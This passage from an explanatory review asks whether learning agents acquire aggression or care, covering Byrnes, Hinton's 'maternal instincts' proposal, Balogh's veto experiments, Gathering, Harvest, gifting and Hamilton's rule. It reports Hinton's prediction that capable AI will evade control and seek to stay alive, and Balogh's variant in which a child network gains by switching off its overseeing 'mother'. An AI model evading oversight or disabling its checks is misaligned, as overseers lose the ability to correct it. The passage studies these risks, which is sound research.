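Half of the table consists of rewards for hostility. If Byrnes is right, evolution has made harm rewarding in itself for humans, as well as useful as a means to an end. He treats the enemy column as the friend column with the sign reversed, and attributes both to one proposed "compassion / spite circuit". That agrees with the arithmetic, where the same weight w had to be well above zero for the gift and well below zero for the pointless attack. An agent built without any of the four rewards would find neither kindness nor cruelty rewarding in itself, though it would still attack when attacking earned it other rewards. Byrnes proposes keeping the friend column, suitably adapted, and omitting the enemy column.

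Even a large w does not guarantee care, because the agent also needs a good measure of the other's gain. Byrnes thinks that a powerful AI with Sympathy Reward alone might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, since that would maximise pleasure. In humans, Approval Reward pushes against such plans by making people proud of respecting what others want, but Byrnes is unsure whether it would restrain a system that no human could catch or shame. He also worries that the sympathy might have the wrong targets, so that an AI ignores people or spends its resources on the welfare of teddy bears. The foragers' attack raises no such problems, because the attacker doesn't need to know what is good or bad for its rival, only that the rival is gone. This asymmetry between harm and help would remain even if both were rewarded equally.

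### The "caring drive" and maternal instincts

*Recreating the caring drive*, an essay posted on an online forum for AI safety, proposes training an agent to care in a simulation. The essay uses parental care as its model because a parent uses its greater abilities to help a weaker creature. The agent would first earn reward for its own survival. Later, a slower and more fragile "baby" agent would appear beside it, and from then on the "mother" would earn reward only for each moment the baby stayed alive. Researchers would then look inside the trained network for whatever produced the caring behaviour and try to rebuild it with humans in the baby's place.

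This plan shares the main premise of Byrnes's argument, because the baby's survival is the mother's only reward. It leaves open what the mother would learn from that reward. According to the essay, survival time is only a stand-in for welfare, and a clever enough mother might keep the baby in something like cryosleep. The hope is that a less clever agent would first find a simpler solution, a general tendency to look after the baby that also works in new surroundings. The essay reports no experiment and states that there is no concrete plan for one.

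Byrnes replied that he would rather work out the code for a caring drive directly. He thought that simulating generations of capable agents would take too long, and that dangerously capable AI would already exist by the time researchers could run even one such lifetime. He also asked why the essay had chosen parenting over helping a good friend, since he thinks the instincts specific to infant care are fairly simple and people largely learn the rest of parenting from their culture. The answer was that friends often have selfish reasons to help each other, as players do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas a baby has little to offer in return, and humans might have as little to offer a superhuman AI.

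In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, proposed a similar idea at a conference in Las Vegas. According to Egan's CNN article *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton thought it hopeless to keep AI submissive, because systems much smarter than people would find ways around any control. He wanted developers to build "maternal instincts" into them instead. He said a mother controlled by her baby was the only available model of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

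Hinton's reasoning resembles the means-to-an-end argument. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes his prediction that smart systems will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. He expected systems to develop these without being taught, whereas developers would have to build in care deliberately. He said it was not clear to him how to do that.

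Hinton expects such care to last once an AI has it. According to Zhao (2025), he said that an AI able to rewrite its own code would keep its maternal instincts, just as most mothers would not switch theirs off. Byrnes's account of planning agents offers some support, since an agent that wants something to happen generally has reason to keep wanting it until it does. But the same reasoning applies to any goal about the future, so an agent that acquired a selfish goal first would also have reason to keep it. The order in which training instils goals could therefore matter a great deal.

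Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of his own. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* summarises LeCun's plan for systems that can act only to fulfil specified objectives, within hard-coded guardrails. The guardrails would include subservience to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as not running people over. LeCun compared them to instincts, and noted that the parental care evolution hard-wired extends to helpless animals of other species. His earlier design for autonomous machines also had a hard-wired reward for perceiving joy in nearby humans, in a passage that Byrnes quotes in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The worry about heroin drips fully applies to that reward, because a drugged person may look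 joyful.

Other replies were less concerned with how to build care. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher and friend of Hinton's, told CNN that his framing was wrong and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection is about what people should want from machines, so it does not address the argument about learning. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI alignment company Softmax, preferred collaborative relationships between people and AI to instilling human values. His alternative depends on humans having something to offer, and the comparison with brewers and yeast shows what may happen when they no longer do.

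The philosopher Paul Thagard objected that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. TechCentral.ie reports his view and adds that a machine could at best simulate care, which would not guarantee how it behaves once incentives change. The chemistry behind an act does not affect whether it counts as care-like behaviour as defined here. The point about incentives is more serious, but it applies to reward as much as to chemistry, because an agent will stop helping if the reward for helping is small and some other reward grows.

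### Must care be a reward?

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, November 2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument. Balogh considers a learner whose objective is its own return and whose inputs carry no information about what happens to the recipient of its actions, and proves that changing which outcomes count as harmful would not change the path its parameters take through training. Such a learner is therefore indifferent to harm rather than hostile. The theorem does not cover a learner whose own food depends on how its companion is doing, which is the usual situation in a shared environment.

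Balogh then shows that care can come from outside the learner's own goals without adding a reward that competes with them. In a small simulated world, people ask a "child" network for water, and each request must be met within two steps. The network also earns reward for a task of its own, and the water may be poisoned. A "mother" network judges each action the child proposes and blocks the harmful ones, and the child learns to reproduce these judgements. Once the mother is gone, the child uses the learned judgements to veto unacceptable actions and chooses among the rest according to its own reward.

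The veto guards against the weakness shown by the gift example. With w at 1, a forager gives up 1 apple to provide 3, but it will not give up 4 to provide 3. Under any fixed weight on another's welfare, the agent's own interests prevail if they are large enough, and Balogh proves the same for a rule that multiplies the value of each action by its acceptability. A veto holds however large those interests are. In tests that combined requests for water with a task involving speech, the protected networks did no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. These conditions were favourable, because Balogh had fixed the list of harms in advance and protected the veto from later training. He has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the veto. In a variant where the child could switch the mother off during its upbringing, it gained by doing so once the reward for care was small enough compared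 with its own reward.

Care therefore needs a source that takes the recipient into account, but that source may be a constraint or an example to imitate instead of a reward. The means-to-an-end argument also describes what reward maximisation favours, and a trained system need not be a perfect maximiser. It may never discover a rewarding attack that takes five precise steps. It may also keep helping out of habit after the help has stopped earning reward, at least until further training removes the habit. The argument may not apply at all to language models, which learn largely by imitating people. Experimenters have also given other agents a stake in each other's welfare.

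For self-interested learners, the forager example supports a narrower prediction than "harm comes first". Where food is plentiful or weapons are weak, they should mostly leave one another alone. Where food is scarce and one agent can easily remove another, they should learn to attack, provided they look far enough ahead. They should not learn to keep giving without getting anything back in any of these cases.

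## The case that incentives and difficulty decide

In the forager example, either agent could attack at any time and only had to decide whether attacking was worthwhile. Agents in a game also have to learn how to act on that decision, since hitting a moving rival and hunting with a partner both take practice. Leibo and colleagues trained agents in two games, Gathering and Wolfpack, and found that neither harm nor cooperation generally came first. What the agents learned depended on what the environment rewarded and on which behaviour was harder to carry out.

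### Sequential social dilemmas

A player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates or defects by making one choice. Outside such games, people and animals cooperate or defect through many small actions, and a single step to the left is neither cooperative nor defecting. Leibo and colleagues therefore used these terms to describe whole policies. They defined a sequential social dilemma as a game played over many steps in which the choice between a cooperative policy and a defecting one has the payoffs of a social dilemma.

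Testing a game against this definition takes policies of both kinds. For Gathering, Leibo and colleagues took peaceful policies from agents trained with plentiful apples and brief removals, and aggressive ones from agents trained with scarce apples and long removals. They then played these policies against each other in pairs and averaged the total rewards. The result is four numbers: R for each of two cooperators, P for each of two defectors, T for a defector who meets a cooperator, and S for that cooperator. The game is a sequential social dilemma if

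R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

Here T > R is greed and P > S is fear. Because agents can fire more or less often, the definition also needs two cut-off rates. Policies that fire less often than the lower rate count as cooperative, those that fire more often than the higher rate count as defecting, and those in between count as neither.

Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, which involve both greed and fear. Greed is the temptation to have all the apples. Fear matters because two agents that both shoot tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while an agent that never shoots back gets no time alone with them. Some of the shooting therefore benefits an agent only because its rival shoots too. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas in some settings and, in others, Chicken, which involves only greed, or Stag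 Hunt, which involves only fear.

### What changed the agents' behaviour

Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning to estimate the value of each action. The network's input was a colour image of the grid, covering 15 squares ahead of the agent and 10 to each side. Training in Gathering lasted 40 million steps, or about 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

In Wolfpack, either wolf could capture the prey by touching it, and every wolf within a set radius received the reward. Joint captures earned a larger reward, on the reasoning that two wolves can better defend a carcass from scavengers. The wolves found two ways to cooperate. They either met first and then hunted together, or one found the prey and waited for the other to arrive.

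The experiments varied both the games and the agents:

| Change | Shooting in Gathering | Lone hunting in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcer apples | More | (no apples) |
| Longer removal of a tagged rival | More | (no removal) |
| Larger reward for a joint capture | (no captures) | Less |
| Wider radius for sharing a capture | (no captures) | Less |
| Less discounting of the future | More | More |
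| More stored experience to learn from | Less | Less |
| Larger neural network | More | Less |

Changes to the games altered what each behaviour was worth, and the agents responded much as one would expect from the forager example. The effect of discounting in Gathering also fits that example. Leibo and colleagues do not explain the effect of discounting in Wolfpack, where one might have expected patient wolves to be the ones that wait for a partner.

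The effects of stored experience and network size are more surprising. Both make an agent more capable, but in Gathering larger networks increased shooting while more stored experience reduced it. Each agent learned from a store of its recent steps, and agents shot less when the store held a million steps instead of 100,000. Leibo and colleagues think that extra experience of a rival helps an agent dodge more than it helps it aim. In Wolfpack, the larger store helped the wolves coordinate.

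*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a summary for general readers, reports that in Gathering the larger network shot more at every level of scarcity. In Wolfpack the larger network cooperated more, so larger networks are not always more hostile. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by suggesting that a larger network has more room for whichever skill is harder, which is shooting in Gathering and joint hunting in Wolfpack. They therefore call cooperation the "easier-to-learn 'default' policy" in games like Gathering, and defection the default in games like Wolfpack.

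This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Leibo and colleagues compared two network sizes and inferred the difficulty of each skill from the result. Researchers could measure difficulty directly by rewarding agents for every hit, counting the training steps until they hit reliably, and doing the same for joint captures. Difficulty also depends partly on the designer's choices. A wider beam or a slower target might have made shooting the easy skill without making peaceful foraging any easier.

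If the explanation is right, help should be at least as hard to learn as attack, and harder than leaving others alone. In each game, the hard behaviour is the one that requires an agent to adjust to what another agent is doing. An agent that feeds or rescues a companion would also have to adjust to the companion's movements, and probably to its needs.

### An orchard that can run out

In Gathering, the apples always grow back, however many the agents pick. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) describes the Commons Game, which later researchers call Harvest, where apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. A patch that agents have picked bare stays bare until the episode ends. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but all of them lose when a patch is bare. The agents again had a beam that earned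 no reward, but it was easier to use than the one in Gathering because it was five squares wide and a single hit removed a rival for 25 steps.

One agent's reward says little about how such a group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures that researchers still use:

- Efficiency is the total number of apples that the group collects per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so 1 means that every agent collects the same amount.
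- Sustainability is the average time in the episode at which agents collect their apples. It is low when they strip the orchard early.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, as opposed to waiting out a removal.

At the start of training the agents wandered around and picked whatever apples they came across. Firing their beams at one another brought no benefit, so they soon learned not to, and peace rose. After about 900 episodes they had become so good at picking that they were stripping the orchard. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random, and the trees were bare about halfway through each episode. The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500 because the agents had begun to shoot one another, and an agent that is out of the game picks nothing, which gives the trees time to regrow. The harvest eventually rose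 slightly above its original level, while peace kept falling. In a version without the beam, the agents used the orchard much less sustainably.

Agents in this game needed many hundreds more episodes to become aggressive than to become peaceful. The delay may have arisen because shooting was hard to learn or because the agents had little incentive to shoot. Apples were plentiful at first, so removing a rival was worth little even to a good shot. Both explanations predict late aggression, and the results cannot separate them.

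The comparison reverses on breadth. The agents began by shooting where apples were very scarce, then also shot where apples were increasingly plentiful. By episode 3,000, a policy that used the beam earned more than one that did not, however many other agents used it, although the group's average reward was highest when seven agents held their fire. Plentiful apples had not really removed the scarcity that caused the aggression, because in this game the shooting was what kept the orchard stocked.

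The agents could learn restraint. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, since any apple it spared would still be there later, whereas on a shared map another agent would take it. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, that agent took over a territory, drove the others out, and kept its trees healthy while the others stripped the rest of the map. It also collected more apples than they did. On maps where walls made territories easier to defend, rewards became less equal, and the first agent to learn to keep others out could hold most of the apples for a long time.

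So self-interested agents came to look after the orchard once they could exclude everyone else from it. The shooting also benefited the group, but only as a side effect, and no agent gave anything up for another.

### Different learners and different reasons to shoot

Later work has reproduced the collapse and recovery, but not with every learning method. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced it with deep Q-networks, though in a single run. They also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly and learns only from its most recent experience. PPO agents stripped the orchard and never recovered, even with prolonged training and a range of settings. The researchers suggest that once every agent is over-harvesting, a PPO agent has no data left from before the over-harvesting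 began, whereas a deep Q-network keeps a store of older experience.

The apples, the beam and the rewards were the same for both kinds of learner, so incentives and the difficulty of the skills don't settle the outcome by themselves. A learner can get stuck before it discovers what would earn more reward. Perolat and colleagues' agents may have used the beam to escape the collapse partly because of how they stored past experience.

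Caftory and colleagues' main experiment changed the reward instead. A shared neural network learned how much to reward each action by comparing whole episodes. If one episode scored better than another on a chosen measure, the network adjusted its rewards to make that ranking more probable, using the formula

P(x preferred to y) = exp(sₓ) / (exp(sₓ) + exp(s_y))

where sₓ and s_y are the total rewards that it would give for episodes x and y. The agents then trained on these learned rewards. With efficiency as the measure, they escaped the collapse. In one version the network had worked out for itself that picking a lone apple deserved less reward than picking one with neighbours. When the measure combined efficiency with peace, the agents became more peaceful without collecting fewer apples. That makes the heavy shooting in the original game look like one way to keep an orchard alive, and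 an avoidable one. Equality and sustainability responded to the same treatment. All this comes from one game with five similar agents, and a computed score stood in for human judgement.

An agent may also shoot often for reasons other than increasing its own harvest. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) linked the agents in Harvest into networks and rewarded each for the apples its neighbours collected as well as its own. Firing reduced the shooter's reward by 1, and a hit reduced the target's by 50. In most networks, an agent with the most neighbours was among the two most frequent shooters, yet it collected the fewest apples. Gao and Ventresca conclude that such agents were punishing over-harvesters to protect the trees for their neighbours.

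This punishment was hard to learn. In a star-shaped network, where one central agent is linked to all the others, that agent learned it in only two runs out of five. In the other three, the outer agents shot at one another indiscriminately and the group did worse than in any other network. A count of shots does not show whom an agent hit, so it would not distinguish an agent that punishes to protect others from one that shoots indiscriminately. Both were aggressive in the sense used here, since both harmed other agents. But the protective agent helped others to its own detriment, and its behavior depended on a reward for others' gains that the agents in Gathering never had.

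*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) used a version of Gathering that removed most of the difficulty of aiming. Language models wrote the agents' policies as code, with ready-made functions for finding a path and targeting the beam. All ten agents ran the same program, and the models were told to maximise the average reward, so there was little to gain from attacking. When a model saw only the average reward between revisions, it still wrote elaborate combat routines. When it also saw scores for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, it divided the orchard into territories and wrote no attacks. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two kinds of program collected almost the same number of apples, 4.58 and 4.59 per step for the whole group.

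Those combat routines count against the view that incentives decide, because they earned no extra reward. However, a language model has already learned associations from its training text about what a game with a beam is for. Gallego's result is therefore weak evidence about agents that learn only from reward, such as a new Q-network, which start without those associations.

### Hawks, doves and pecking orders

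Aggression and restraint are equally easy in a game where each is a single choice. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) used such a game, Chicken, in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Two players each choose "hawk" or "dove". A player earns the most by playing hawk against a dove, less when both play dove, still less by playing dove against a hawk, and the least when both play hawk. Playing hawk lowers the other player's reward whatever that player chooses. Six agents trained together in random pairs, and each could observe only which agent it was facing.

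The agents formed pecking orders. In nearly every pair, one came to play hawk and the other to give way, so hawk and dove were about equally common across a group. With difficulty removed as a factor, neither behaviour had an advantage. Giving way isn't care, however, because the dove also spares itself a damaging clash.

Chance seems to have decided which agent became dominant. Rachum and colleagues trained 300 groups and got 248 different hierarchies. Six agents can form 720 different rankings, and 300 random draws would give about 245 different ones on average. But only 17 of the 248 hierarchies contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If a coin toss had settled each pair's relationship, about 98 per cent of groups would have had a cycle. An agent's early success as a hawk against one opponent probably makes it more hawkish towards the rest, much as animals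 that win one fight are more likely to win the next.

The hierarchies depended on agents recognising one another. When Rachum and colleagues made the agents' information about their opponents less reliable, the difference between dominant and subordinate behaviour shrank. The hierarchies could also persist after most of their members were replaced. Two experienced agents placed among four untrained ones passed on the old hierarchy, and the newcomers' relationships with one another matched it with a median accuracy of 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

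This is some of the better evidence that a pattern of aggression can last, but the pattern doesn't require a stubborn habit. Once a hawk faces a dove, neither can do better by changing alone, so the dove's yielding lasts as long as the hawk's aggression.

The split into hawk and dove also appears in a task with no conflict over food. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two identical deep Q-learners to cross a grid without colliding. One learned to walk straight across and the other learned to wait or step aside, although they could have shared the work of avoiding each other. The agent that went straight was whichever had happened to reach its goal first in training. Reddi and Vinnicombe call its strategy aggressive, but it harms nobody as long as the other agent gives way. Its head start resembles that of the first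 agent to hold a territory in the Commons Game, since in both cases an early accident gave one of two equally capable learners a lasting advantage.

### The missing helping action

Agents in Gathering cannot show care in a recognisable way. An agent can step in four directions, turn left or right, fire its beam or stand still. It cannot carry an apple to another agent, bring a removed agent back early or shield one from a shot. At best, it could leave an apple for the other agent, giving up the reward for itself. But the experiment measured only how often agents fired, and an observer could hardly tell whether an agent had left an apple out of generosity or because it was bad at collecting them.

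The scale therefore runs from frequent attacks to none, and the kindest behaviour it can record is leaving a neighbour alone. Perolat and colleagues' four measures have the same limit, since a group could score perfectly on equality, sustainability and peace without any agent helping another. These games can show when self-interested learners attack and when they stop, but not that they prefer attacking to helping, because the designers gave them a weapon and no way to help.

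A fair test of helping in Gathering would require adding an unrewarded beam that returns a removed agent to play, and some apples too heavy for one agent to pick. Reviving a partner would then bring a benefit later, and would take similar aim to removing a rival. If agents still learned to remove rivals sooner than to revive partners when the two benefits were equal, that would be evidence that aggression is easier to learn.

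Some games do include an action that benefits others. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless somebody clears waste from a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it cleans. Gao and Ventresca trained ordinary self-interested agents in Cleanup for comparison, and these averaged a reward of only about 3 per episode, against 48 in Harvest. The games differ in other ways, but the low reward suggests that few agents did much cleaning. Cleaning is also closer to cooperation than to care, because a cleaner can eat some of the apples it helps to grow.

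Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to filling the gap. They gave ten agents in Harvest the usual weapon and a "gifting beam" of the same range, which split a reward of 1 among all the agents it reached. In one version the giver lost 1 each time. In two others it gave from a separate budget that it couldn't keep, so giving didn't reduce its own reward. For comparison, they trained agents with no gifting beam, whose behaviour closely matched Perolat and colleagues' results.

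Only the agents whose gifts reduced their own reward avoided the collapse of the orchard. Their harvest dipped slightly, then peaked nearly 2,000 episodes sooner than in the other groups. They also started shooting one another much earlier, and the shooting levelled off at about the time the harvest peaked. The early shooting may therefore have saved the orchard, as it had in the original game, with the gifts contributing indirectly. All the groups ended with the same level of peace, so being able to give did not make the agents stop shooting.

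Early in training, the agents whose gifts were deducted from their own reward gave away more reward than they collected from apples. This is weak evidence of generosity, because agents at that stage act largely at random and are poor at finding apples. Lupu and Precup treat the effect as temporary. They also point out that the deduction discourages giving unless giving brings some indirect advantage. The forager example implies the same for any agent with no stake in its companion's welfare.

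A gift of this kind is also an unusual form of help. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) objects that earlier gifting research moved only reward signals between agents, never a resource that the recipient needed for its task. The gifting beam changes what the recipient learns by strengthening whatever it did just before, much as a training treat does, whereas food would change what it can do next.

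Gifts can still help self-interested agents to cooperate. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) reports that gifts that reduced the giver's own reward often made deep Q-learners more likely to settle on the outcome that was best for both in coordination games such as Stag Hunt. In Stag Hunt, each agent does best by joining the hunt if the other does, so the difficulty is the risk that the other won't join, and neither has to make a lasting sacrifice. The paper also proves that in games played only once, such gifts leave behaviour at equilibrium unchanged. Gifting can steer learners towards a good outcome that was already stable, but it doesn't make a losing sacrifice worthwhile.

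Lupu and Precup's agents also could not tell one another apart or see what others had done, so they could not return a favour to the agent that did it or withhold gifts from one that never gave. Rachum and colleagues' agents likewise needed to recognise their opponents before they could form stable dominance relations.

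## The case that care can grow from kinship and reciprocity

Many animals, unlike Lupu and Precup's agents, live near relatives and repeatedly meet companions whose favours they can return. Biologists explain most costly help by one of these two facts. On this view, care and cooperation need no special training pressure, because selection favours help between relatives, and self-interested learners come to cooperate once they meet often enough to reward or punish one another. The evidence on kinship comes mostly from evolution, while much of the evidence on reciprocity comes from learning agents.

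### Hamilton's rule

Helping a relative can spread a gene even if the helper has fewer offspring as a result. *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* explains that a gene becomes more common if it leaves more copies than its alternatives, whether the helper or the recipient passes those copies on. Hamilton turned this idea into a condition that a short calculation can reproduce.

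Suppose a fraction p of a population carries a gene that makes them help others, and each offspring inherits its genes from one parent. An act of help reduces the helper's number of offspring by c and increases the recipient's by b. Relatedness, r, is the probability that the recipient has the gene through recent shared ancestry with the helper. Otherwise, the recipient has the gene with probability p, like any other member of the population. Its overall chance of having the gene is therefore r + (1 − r)p.

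The act adds b − c offspring to the population, and b[r + (1 − r)p] − c of them carry the gene. The gene becomes more common if

b[r + (1 − r)p] − c > p(b − c)

which simplifies to (1 − p)(rb − c) > 0, and so to Hamilton's rule:

rb > c

Suppose relatedness (r) is 0.5, the recipient gains three offspring (b) and the helper gives up one (c). Then rb is 1.5, which is greater than c, so the gene for helping spreads. If one animal in ten already carries the gene, the recipient has it with probability 0.55. Each act then adds two offspring to the population, including 0.65 carriers on average, when 0.2 would be enough to keep the gene's share constant. If the recipient is a random stranger, the population still gains two offspring, but the number of carriers falls by 0.7 on average and the gene becomes rarer.

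| Recipient | Relatedness r | rb − c, with b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twin | 1 | +2 |
| Own child or full sibling | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Half-sibling | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| First cousin | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| Unrelated | 0 | −1 |

The forager's gift had the same threshold of one third. But the weight w was part of the forager's reward, whereas r depends on ancestry, and the helper doesn't need to know it.

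Researchers can seldom measure b and c in nature, so Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated small foraging robots in groups of eight. A robot that pushed a food item to a white wall could keep the credit or split it among the other seven. Its genes set the 33 connections of a neural network that controlled both its wheels and this choice. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness (r) with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b) and ran 20 populations for each combination for 500 generations. At first, the robots shared about half of their items. Sharing became common where r was greater than c/b, nearly disappeared where r was smaller, and drifted where the two were equal.

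Those robots had a ready-made choice between keeping and sharing. Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) set a harder problem in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*. Up to 2,500 agents lived on a grid where plants grew, and each needed energy to survive and reproduce. An agent could give one plant's worth of energy to a neighbour. Offspring inherited their parent's network with small random changes. No agent learned during its life, and the researchers specified no reward or fitness score.

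Parent agents evolved to feed their offspring, and they fed them more, and more selectively, in worlds where infants struggled to survive alone. The agents could see which infants were their own. Hiding this information weakened the effect, but scattering newborns at random across the grid weakened it considerably more, so the feeding depended more on being next to offspring than on recognising them.

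This is care-like behaviour that evolved without anyone specifying it as a goal. It doesn't show that care evolves more readily than aggression, because these agents, unlike those in Gathering, could not attack.

Some animals also help relatives other than their offspring. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) found from long-term records of this small bird that helping to feed other parents' chicks reduces the helpers' survival. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* estimates that this kind of shared care occurs in 15 to 25 per cent of bird species but only about 3 per cent of mammals, partly because only mothers can produce milk.

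### Reciprocity

Kinship cannot explain why animals help non-relatives. *Evolution of Cooperation* credits the biologist Robert Trivers with the standard explanation, that selection may favour helping a non-relative who later helps in return.

Suppose two players meet repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability q that they will meet again. In each round, either can pay c to give the other b. One player uses tit-for-tat, which means helping in the first round and then copying whatever the other did last. A partner who always helps gains b − c in every round, or (b − c)/(1 − q) in total on average. A partner who never helps gains b once and nothing afterwards. Helping is the better policy if

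(b − c)/(1 − q) > b

which simplifies to

qb > c

The chance of meeting again thus replaces relatedness. In the prisoner's dilemma table near the start, b is 3 and c is 1, so q must be above one third. A learner that discounts the future needs a higher q.

This condition shows when mutual help can last, but not how it begins. Someone who helps a partner that never helps loses c and gets nothing back. If both players always defect, neither gains by changing alone, so that outcome is also stable. This makes reciprocity hard to learn from scratch, even when both players would benefit from it.

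Reciprocity also needs some record of past favours. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes robots that could not remember the past. When each robot's partner was its clone, helping evolved to a high level. When partners were random, the robots evolved to avoid helping, and did it less often than chance would produce. Some animals do seem to return favours, and vampire bats that share blood are a well-known case. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity and generalized reciprocity decision rules* reports evidence that reindeer also reciprocate when they nurse one another's calves. Under generalised reciprocity, an animal that has received help from anyone becomes more likely to help anyone else, so it need not remember who helped it.

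### From offspring to strangers

People sometimes run into burning buildings to save strangers who are neither relatives nor likely to repay them. The psychologist Stephanie Preston argues that such rescues use a brain system that evolved for looking after offspring. *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* describes this system as switching an animal from avoiding newborns to approaching them. Giving birth can cause the switch, but so can time spent near newborns, even in males and in females that have never had young. The system includes the medial preoptic area, which is critical for retrieving pups, and regions involved in reward. Because the system can lead animals to protect unrelated young, Preston suggests that it also drives people to help unrelated adults.

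If she is right, the urge to help should be strongest towards people who, like infants, are vulnerable, distressed and in immediate need of something the observer can provide. *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes* reports preliminary support for this from research on people, with the caveat that the same instinct can lead to decisions that sacrifice a lot to help very few people.

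The primatologist Frans de Waal, who developed a theory of empathy with Preston, also traced empathy to parental care. In his account, seeing another's distress automatically produces a similar state in the observer. He thought this emotional contagion was the oldest form of empathy, and that mothers who responded to their young in this way raised more of them. Some species later evolved concern for the sufferer, as when a chimpanzee consoles the loser of a fight. A few can also take another's point of view, which lets them fit their help to what the other needs.

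Contagion alone would not produce help, because a distressed observer can also find relief by walking away. Preston's offspring-care system would explain why the observer approaches instead. The two accounts therefore complement each other, but in both, human altruism comes from a motive that had already evolved to benefit relatives.

That motive can extend to strangers. *Parental Brain Through Time*, by Kuroda, Fukumitsu and colleagues, explains that care starts when an animal perceives a small, distressed member of its species, whether or not the two are related. "Misplaced parental care" is therefore common and sometimes crosses species. Under Hamilton's rule, a tendency to feed any crying infant can still spread despite such mistakes. With b at 3 and c at 1, it spreads if the parent's average relatedness to the infants it helps is above one third, which is true when more than two thirds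 are its own and the rest are unrelated. A more selective parent would waste less help but would sometimes reject its own young.

Kuroda and colleagues describe an experiment by Huang and colleagues on common marmosets, small monkeys that raise their young in family groups. The experimenters put an infant in a closed box across 50 centimetres of water. Adults readily jumped across and opened the box, even for an unrelated infant, provided that the infant was less than a month old and their own family had one of that age. They rarely rescued their own mates or older juveniles. But parents of young infants rescued a trapped mate when the experimenters played recorded infant calls from the mate's side of the water.

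The experiment supports Preston's view that infant cues can trigger help for others, but it shows how narrow those cues can be, since a long-term partner in trouble did not prompt help without an infant's voice.

A comparison across species is more suggestive. Burkart and colleagues tested whether members of 15 primate species, including human children, would give food to their group when they could not get any themselves. The best predictor was how much animals other than the mother help raise the young, ahead of brain size and cooperative hunting. Chimpanzees are intelligent but barely helped. Kuroda and colleagues regard this as strong support for a parental origin of altruism. Another possible explanation is that animals that raise young together depend on one another, so feeding a group member may eventually benefit the giver.

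### Rewarding agents for their relatives' success

Engineers can assign kinship to artificial agents. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave each agent a string of made-up genes and defined the similarity between two agents, h, as the share of positions at which their strings match. Each agent's reward was its own payoff plus h times the other's payoff. In biology, the corresponding sum is called "inclusive fitness", an individual's own reproductive success plus its effects on relatives' success, weighted by relatedness.

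Two agents that share three genes out of four have an h of 0.75. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, an agent facing a cooperator now earns 3 + 0.75 × 3 = 5.25 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. An agent facing a defector earns 3 by cooperating and 1.75 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases, so there is no longer a dilemma. With an h of 0.25, defecting is still better in both cases.

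Rosseau and colleagues created 64 agents, one for each possible string of six binary genes. All played against one another, using Q-learning with a discount factor of zero. The agents could tell their opponents apart but could not see their genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents for whom h was above c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts, and they all defected without the added reward. In another experiment, agents had to treat every partner alike and mostly met members of their own community. Some cooperation appeared without the added reward, but the reward increased it, especially when there were few links between communities.

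The match with Hamilton's rule mainly confirms that Q-learning found the best action, because an agent that maximises its own payoff plus h times another's will give up c to provide b whenever hb exceeds c. The similarity measure also differs from biological relatedness. Two of these agents picked at random share half their genes on average, whereas relatedness between random members of a population is zero. With b at 3 and c at 1, the agents would therefore help an average stranger, but a real gene with that effect would die out.

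Rosseau and colleagues plan to move to a world where agents gather food, reproduce and fight. They expect that when food is scarce, agents that share 20 per cent of their genes with each other may fight, while both stay on good terms with a type that shares 60 per cent with each. Kinship would then give the same agents reasons for both care and aggression.

### Learning that others learn

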